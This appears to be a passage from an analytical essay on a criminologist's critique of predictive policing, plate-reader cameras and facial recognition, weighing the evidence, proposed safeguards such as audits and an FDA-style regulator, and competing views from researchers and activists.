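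Police say they place cameras according to crime. The Newport News chief, Steve Drew, told WHRO that he follows data on violence and calls for service, and that residents of the affected areas seem very supportive. The study is descriptive, so it can't show whether police would have put fewer cameras in white neighbourhoods with the same level of crime. Ludwig goes too far in calling race and class the "primary predictors" of where the cameras are. Biased crime records could also affect where cameras go, though probably less where police rely on homicide data.

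Even if crime explains every camera's location, people in those neighbourhoods still have more of their ordinary journeys recorded. Steven Keener, one of the researchers, told WHRO that in some tracts it is almost impossible to go to work or take a child to nursery without passing a camera. WHRO (2026) also found that outside law enforcement agencies had accessed one small Virginia town's data nearly seven million times in a year, and that federal agencies had tried thousands of times to get local data for immigration enforcement. Virginia has since limited access to state officials.

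The Border Patrol goes further by using plate records to flag "suspicious" driving patterns. It screens everyone's journeys for possible suspects, whereas police use a facial recognition search to identify someone after a crime. Even if the software reads every plate correctly, it can still flag mostly innocent people, because smugglers are rare. Suppose 100 of a million drivers are smuggling something, and the software flags 90 of them along with 1% of everyone else. It will flag 10,089 drivers, of whom fewer than one in a hundred are smugglers. These numbers are invented, but any search for rare offenders among ordinary drivers has this problem.

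Cummings's remark about citizenship seems most accurate here. Police have always been able to watch cars on public roads, but they couldn't previously keep a searchable record of nearly everyone's movements, or stop a driver because software flagged the route as unusual. The cameras do have benefits. WTVR (2026) reported that they helped solve two fatal hit-and-runs in Richmond, Virginia, and Drew says they have helped with kidnappings and shootings.

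The public has had some influence, usually after the cameras were installed. By August 2026, 95 American municipalities had rejected or cancelled Flock contracts, according to a volunteer group cited in WVTF's *As Flock surveillance spreads, Virginia communities push back* (2026). Henrico County and Richmond announced that they would end theirs in October, though Richmond's mayor has not ruled out buying cameras from another company.

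### The algorithmic force score

Cummings's answer to the lack of oversight was the algorithmic force score. Sarah Adams and Claire Setser, students in UVA's online master's course in data science, built the first model and worked through a large amount of existing data for their final project. The team planned to put the score in an app that tracked tools by police force and postcode, so that people could see what their police used and how it affected them. It also hoped to work with people in Charlottesville, where the university is based.

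At a Martin Luther King Day event, probably in 2022, Cummings said she planned to launch the tool that March, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Democratizing Data Science*. There has been no sign of a launch, a published method or any scores since then, so the project appears to have stalled.

The idea is still worth considering, because a reliable score would give residents something specific to raise with a city council. It would require a complete inventory of each force's tools. Hampton Roads residents got a list of camera locations only because a judge unsealed it. Police forces may not have a full inventory themselves. A commissioner at the 2024 hearing cited a GAO finding that 13 of 14 federal agencies using facial recognition did not track their employees' use of outside systems. The inventory would also have to include tools a force borrows, since the Maryland detectives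 who had Williams arrested didn't need facial recognition software of their own.

The score would then need weights, and these can determine the result. For example, an analyst might rate two police forces from 0 to 10 on how heavily they use each of two tools.

| | Plate readers | Facial recognition | Total, equal weights | Total, facial recognition counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force A | 9 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
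| Force B | 3 | 6 | 9 | 15 |

Force A is slightly worse with equal weights, but Force B is much worse if facial recognition counts double. No choice of weights is neutral, because it depends on whether one minds a small risk of wrongful arrest more than constant tracking. The designers would have to publish their weights and show how other weights would change the rankings.

Outcome data would help settle some of this. If the score measures impact, forces with high scores should have more mistaken stops, wrongful arrests or searches of innocent people's records than similar forces with low scores. To test this, forces would have to log each search and what followed, including cases where the lead was wrong. Without those logs, the score would mostly measure how much equipment a force has bought, and a careful force could get the same rating as a reckless one.

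Using postcodes is also a problem because a plate reader records whoever drives past, including people who live elsewhere, and a postcode average can hide a cluster of cameras on a few streets. The Hampton Roads study avoided the second problem by using exact camera locations and census tracts. It measured only one technology in one region, but it gave residents much of what Cummings had promised them.

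## Does Cummings want these tools banned, reformed or regulated?

Cummings has criticised predictive policing at length without asking for a ban. At the National Academies workshop on 24 and 25 June 2024, David Weisburd asked the final panel whether the practice was worth pursuing. According to the National Academies, Cummings answered that the risk depends on what people do with a prediction. The risk is low if a forecast leads a city to install better lighting or clean up a park, but high if it leads to harassment or unconstitutional searches.

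She also thought predictive policing wasn't fully ready to be deployed, though it could help with some aspects of fighting crime, according to Crime and Justice News' *Does 'Predictive Policing' Replace Human Judgment With Algorithms?*, which came out the following week. She explained that "we still don't understand how we are coding risks".

Nancy La Vigne gave the workshop an example of the low-risk kind. A project at Rutgers University in Newark, New Jersey, used Risk Terrain Modeling to map gun violence and found that it clustered around bodegas (corner shops). Residents interviewed the owners and customers, the project put up lights, and some violent crimes became less common. La Vigne didn't compare these streets with similar ones that got no lights, so crime might have fallen anyway. Lighting also wouldn't suit PredPol's forecasts, which each covered a single shift.

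Cummings is more hostile to lists of people. In November 2024, in Freedom 106.5 FM's *GANG DATABASE IN THE MAKING*, she discussed a plan by Caricom, the bloc of Caribbean states, for a regional gang database. She said that a misspelt name or a wrong date of birth could mark an innocent person as a gang member, and that people usually can't get off such a list. She asked who audits these databases, and wanted databases of victims, crime scenes and wounds instead. But she said the police could have their gang database if they found it useful for tracking people, as long as they still built each case on evidence.

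Cummings's view on banning facial recognition is unclear. In the 2021 Carnegie Council podcast, her fellow guest Nicholas Davis said governments should ban law enforcement from using it in public areas. Cummings replied that she totally agreed with him, but Davis had since moved on to other subjects and she went on to discuss good governance, so she may not have been endorsing the ban.

### Her comments on hot spots in 2026

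In a Facebook post, Cummings objected to calling whole communities hot spots. She wrote that reducing crime "requires place-based analysis" and that labelling a community adds to stigma and misdirects resources, 103FM reported. The post probably dates from between January and early April 2026, because she complained that officials had switched to the word "zones", and the government of Trinidad and Tobago announced a bill in January to create Zones of Special Operations, according to the Trinidad Guardian's *Criminologist warns ZOSO plan may fail to address violent crime* (2026).

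Research supports Cummings on the size of hot spots. In Port of Spain in 2014, half of all crimes happened on 3% of street segments, and 74% of segments had no recorded crime, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *4 ways the Caribbean can improve security in neighbourhoods*. Weisburd, Uding and colleagues (2024) report in *It's Not as Bad as People Think the Place Is* that in most cities about half of crime happens on 5% of streets. A label for a whole community therefore covers many streets with little crime.

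A smaller map unit doesn't correct a biased record, though. If the police have spent years searching people for drugs on one corner, a precise map of their records will mark that corner. Chance also affects small units more. Suppose a city has 1,000 street segments with the same risk, and each averages one crime a year. In a typical year, about 19 will have four or more crimes by chance alone and look like hot spots. An analyst would need several years of data to tell these from places with a lasting problem.

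Her own comments on Caribbean data make her position harder to defend. She objected to the gang database partly because the region struggles to collect reliable information, which is also an argument against detailed crime maps. Her position is stronger on murder, the main subject of her post about the March state of emergency, because murder records depend much less on police discretion than drug records do.

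In that post she also called for analysis of "patterns of retaliation, network dynamics" and the points where investigations get stuck, 103FM reported. Chicago's Strategic Subject List grew out of network research that found people arrested alongside a future murder victim were at higher risk themselves. This kind of analysis requires collecting names. Studying patterns without scoring anyone could avoid recreating the lists Cummings dislikes, but she didn't say how the police should do the analysis.

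### The safeguards she asks for

Cummings wants developers to examine the data before they build anything. In 2021 she said they should ask who collected the records and why, and who classified and analysed them. At the workshop she said people have a right to know when, where, why and how the police use a technology, and what its limitations are. She wanted audits and impact assessments before anyone used a tool on people. She also wanted police officers and their leaders to understand the data and algorithms well enough to notice ethical problems.

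The National Academies proceedings mistakenly attribute the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" to Cummings. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint in October 2022 as guidance without legal force. The five rights listed in the proceedings match the Blueprint's five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative with the ability to opt out where appropriate. The rapporteur may have misunderstood a slide.

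Some of these rights don't fit police work well. A person can ask for a human to review an automated loan decision, but can't opt out of a forecast for the street they live on. The right to an explanation is more practical. For a burglary map, the explanation might only be that several burglaries happened nearby last week. For someone on an offender list, it could reveal a wrong conviction or a mistaken identity.

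The training she wants would have to cover what officers do with a prediction as well as how the software works. John Hollywood of the research organisation RAND, who evaluated Chicago's list, told the workshop that officers there had little guidance. Some tried to tell everyone on the list that they were on it, while others stopped listed people they saw on the street, according to the National Academies.

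Her most ambitious proposal is a body like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to oversee the accuracy, security and documentation of police algorithms. The FDA requires evidence that a new drug is safe and effective before a company can sell it. But if the danger depends on the police response, as Cummings argues, testing the software can't show that it is safe. The regulator would have to approve a forecast for a particular use, such as a burglary map for visible patrols with no extra stops, and then check that officers kept to that use.

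### What happened to the federal rules

At the workshop, Cummings cited a 2023 executive order on AI and a 2024 memo that set minimum protections for civil rights and safety when federal agencies use AI. President Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025. He also revoked the 2022 order on policing, which had helped bring about the workshop.

The Office of Management and Budget replaced the memo in April 2025. The new version gave agencies a year to comply and still requires them to test "high-impact" uses of AI before deployment, assess their impact, keep monitoring them, train staff, maintain human oversight and provide a way to appeal. It dropped the earlier memo's specific instructions to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, and to let people opt out where practicable. The new memo therefore keeps some form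 of the audits and training Cummings asks for, but weakens public notice and the protections against discrimination.

Neither memo applied to city police departments, which ran most of the programmes she criticises. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, suggested at the workshop that the federal government could make grants to local forces conditional on evaluation, auditing and controls.

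The European Union has gone further by banning some person-based predictive policing. The ban, which took effect in February 2025, covers predictions that a person will commit a crime if those predictions rely solely on profiling or personality traits. It doesn't cover forecasts about places. Hollywood's statement to the workshop that the EU had banned person-based predictive policing was therefore too broad.

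### Does prediction reduce crime?

If forecasts don't prevent crime, there is little reason to accept even a small risk from them. The experiment that defenders cite most took place in Philadelphia. Jerry Ratcliffe, a Temple University criminologist and former police officer, and his colleagues used software to forecast crime in each of the city's 20 police districts. They chose three 500-by-500-foot squares per district, according to CNA's *The Use of Predictive Analytics in Policing Bulletin*, and randomly assigned areas to four conditions. In the first, officers were told about the forecast. In the second, a marked police car patrolled the squares, and in the third, an unmarked car did. In the fourth, policing went on as usual.

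Property crime fell by 31% with marked cars, and violent crime did not change. According to the National Academies, Ratcliffe pointed out that the 31% amounted to three fewer crimes over three months in three squares. Those squares would therefore have had about ten crimes without the cars, instead of about seven.

These numbers are too small for a firm conclusion. Even if crime varied only by chance, the researchers would have needed about 14 districts with marked cars and 14 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 31% reduction. They had 20 districts, split among four conditions. Ratcliffe and Ralph Taylor later put "statistical powerlessness" in the title of a paper on trials of this kind. The design also can't separate the forecast's effect from the car's, because no marked cars patrolled squares that an analyst had picked from an ordinary crime map.

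Youngsub Lee of University College London and his colleagues reviewed the wider evidence in 2024. They put only six of 161 studies in their two strongest categories, which were for randomised real-world tests of a police response. The other 155 checked predictions against past data, which can't show whether the police prevented any crime. Three of the six also checked for displacement, where crime moves elsewhere.

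| Target | Police response | Result | Checked for displacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various crimes | Changes to places, patrols and arrests | 19.8% reduction | Yes |
| Social harm, including drug overdoses | Car or foot patrols | Estimated cost fell by $38.60 per 10.4 minutes of policing | Yes |
| Property and violent crime in Philadelphia | Forecast alone, marked car or unmarked car | 31% less property crime with marked cars only | Yes |
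| Traffic crashes | Highly visible vehicle stops | 15.9% fewer fatal crashes and 30.8% fewer injury crashes | No |
| Violence | Targeted police presence and CCTV | Hospital admissions fell from 7 to 5 per 100,000 people, but rose from 5 to 8 in comparison areas | No |
| Property crime | Directed patrols | No significant effect | No |

Some of these studies have little to do with the software Cummings criticises. The first used emergency calls and officers' opinions, and the fourth was about road safety. Lee concluded that predictive models can reduce crime, but that the evidence is not yet strong enough to outweigh the concerns about them.

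Jillian Snider of the R Street Institute wrote in July 2026 that there was still little rigorous, independent proof that place-based prediction works. The 2026 Baltimore simulation doesn't provide that proof, because it left out any effect of patrols on crime.

The evidence for scoring individuals is worse. Chicago's first list named 426 people who, Hollywood said, were about 500 times as likely as the average resident to become murder victims. Three of the city's 405 murder victims over the next year were on the list. In a city of about 2.7 million people, that is roughly 47 times the average risk. At 500 times, about 32 people on the list would have been murdered. According to the National Academies, RAND's evaluation found that people on the list were no more or less likely to become victims than a comparison group, and that the pilot did not appear to reduce gun violence.

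Thomas Abt, who directs a centre on violence reduction at the University of Maryland, doesn't count focused deterrence as predictive policing, since it uses simple analysis of actual criminal conduct. Police, residents and social services identify people at high risk of violence, warn them, offer them help, and use targeted enforcement if the violence continues. A 2018 review found notable reductions in crime in 19 of 24 studies, but none of the 24 was a randomised trial, and the effects were smaller in the more rigorous ones. Focused deterrence still requires someone to decide who belongs to a violent group, so Cummings's questions about gang databases apply to it too.

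### How abolitionists, reformers and defenders answer her

Shakeer Rahman of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which campaigned against the Los Angeles programmes, rejects the idea that better technology will fix policing. According to the National Academies, he told the workshop that predictive tools expand police resources, discretion and power, and make conduct that people would otherwise find troubling seem legitimate. On this view, an FDA-style regulator could make things worse, because the police could answer any complaint by pointing to its approval. Rahman also thinks that weighing the harms and benefits is a political question that experts can't settle. He would put the money into housing and education.

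When a participant asked whether predictions could help police connect people with services or improve public spaces, as in the lighting example, Rahman replied that the police may be the wrong institution for the job. Cummings partly agrees. She said in 2021 that communities need help that "may not be law enforcement interventions". But she still wants the police to use data, and she hasn't explained what would stop them from treating an approved forecast as a reason for more enforcement.

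The end of Operation LASER gives some support to both of them. The 2019 audit that led to its closure found that 112 of the 637 people in the "chronic offender" database had no points under the department's own rules. The audit worked, as Cummings would hope, but it came after the programme had been running for years, and only because local activists had raised concerns.

If the question is political, public opinion matters too. Scott Mourtgos of the Salt Lake City police told the workshop about a large, representative survey in which people supported algorithmic policing. That is evidence against the claim that the public rejects it, although a majority can easily approve of patrols that mostly affect other people's neighborhoods.

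Ferguson agrees with Cummings that identifying risk is harmless in itself and that the response causes the problems. His limits are stricter than hers. He would exclude from the data any crimes that officers discover themselves, along with public disorder and quality-of-life offences, which would remove the drug records that caused the problem in Oakland. He would require democratic approval, written policies and field tests before the police adopt a tool. He also argues that a prediction should never count towards the legal grounds for stopping someone. Cummings's questions about data could lead a developer to the same decisions, but the developer could also answer all of them and still use the arrest records.

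Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, explains why a rule on stops may be necessary. The Fourth Amendment requires an officer to have "reasonable suspicion" before stopping a person or car. Courts consider all the circumstances when judging this, and they already let police rely on tips and informants. Joh expects them to accept predictions in the same way. This weakens the line Cummings drew at the workshop between a harmless response and an unconstitutional search, because a forecast could help make an otherwise illegal stop lawful without leaving the person stopped any better off.

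Joh wants predictions to aid human judgment, but said they were replacing it in many cases, according to Crime and Justice News. Keeping a human in charge doesn't remove the risk. She described an officer who remembers that an area has often come up in forecasts and keeps going back there, even on days when the software hasn't flagged it. An audit of the software would not detect this.

Defenders of data-driven policing ask what Cummings is comparing it with. Ratcliffe recalled that sergeants used to send extra officers wherever they expected trouble, a method with its own biases and no record to inspect. In another Philadelphia study, his algorithm was significantly better than police officers and analysts at identifying people likely to cause serious harm. But Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, cited research in which ordinary people predicted reoffending about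 as well as an algorithm did. In the Los Angeles trial, the algorithm and the analysts produced a similar racial mix of arrests, which suggests that dropping the software would not remove the bias.

Cummings comes closest to replying when she says that data and AI look neutral although they depend on human judgment. If officers, judges and residents trust a computer more than a sergeant, the same bias may be harder to challenge when it comes from software. This is plausible, but a department can store every forecast for researchers to examine, while a sergeant's hunch leaves no record to audit.

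Jens Ludwig, an economist at the University of Chicago, thinks dismissing data-driven policing would be a lost opportunity, but he also called for an agency like the FDA to block programmes whose overall effect is harmful. He and Cummings would probably disagree about what the agency should measure. Ludwig wants it to weigh harms against benefits, including how residents feel about the police, so a large enough fall in crime could justify some harm. Cummings talks about rights, and the fact that a programme works well for most people usually doesn't justify violating them.

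Abt mainly objects to the term "predictive policing". He fears that using it for everything from gang lists to hot spot patrols will turn cities against methods that work. He would welcome technology that narrows the state's reach and be more suspicious of technology that widens it. Cummings did group many approaches together at the workshop, where she warned that communities could feel victimised again whatever name the police used. But two years later, in Trinidad and Tobago, she defended hot spot research against officials who had stretched the term "hot spot" to cover whole communities.
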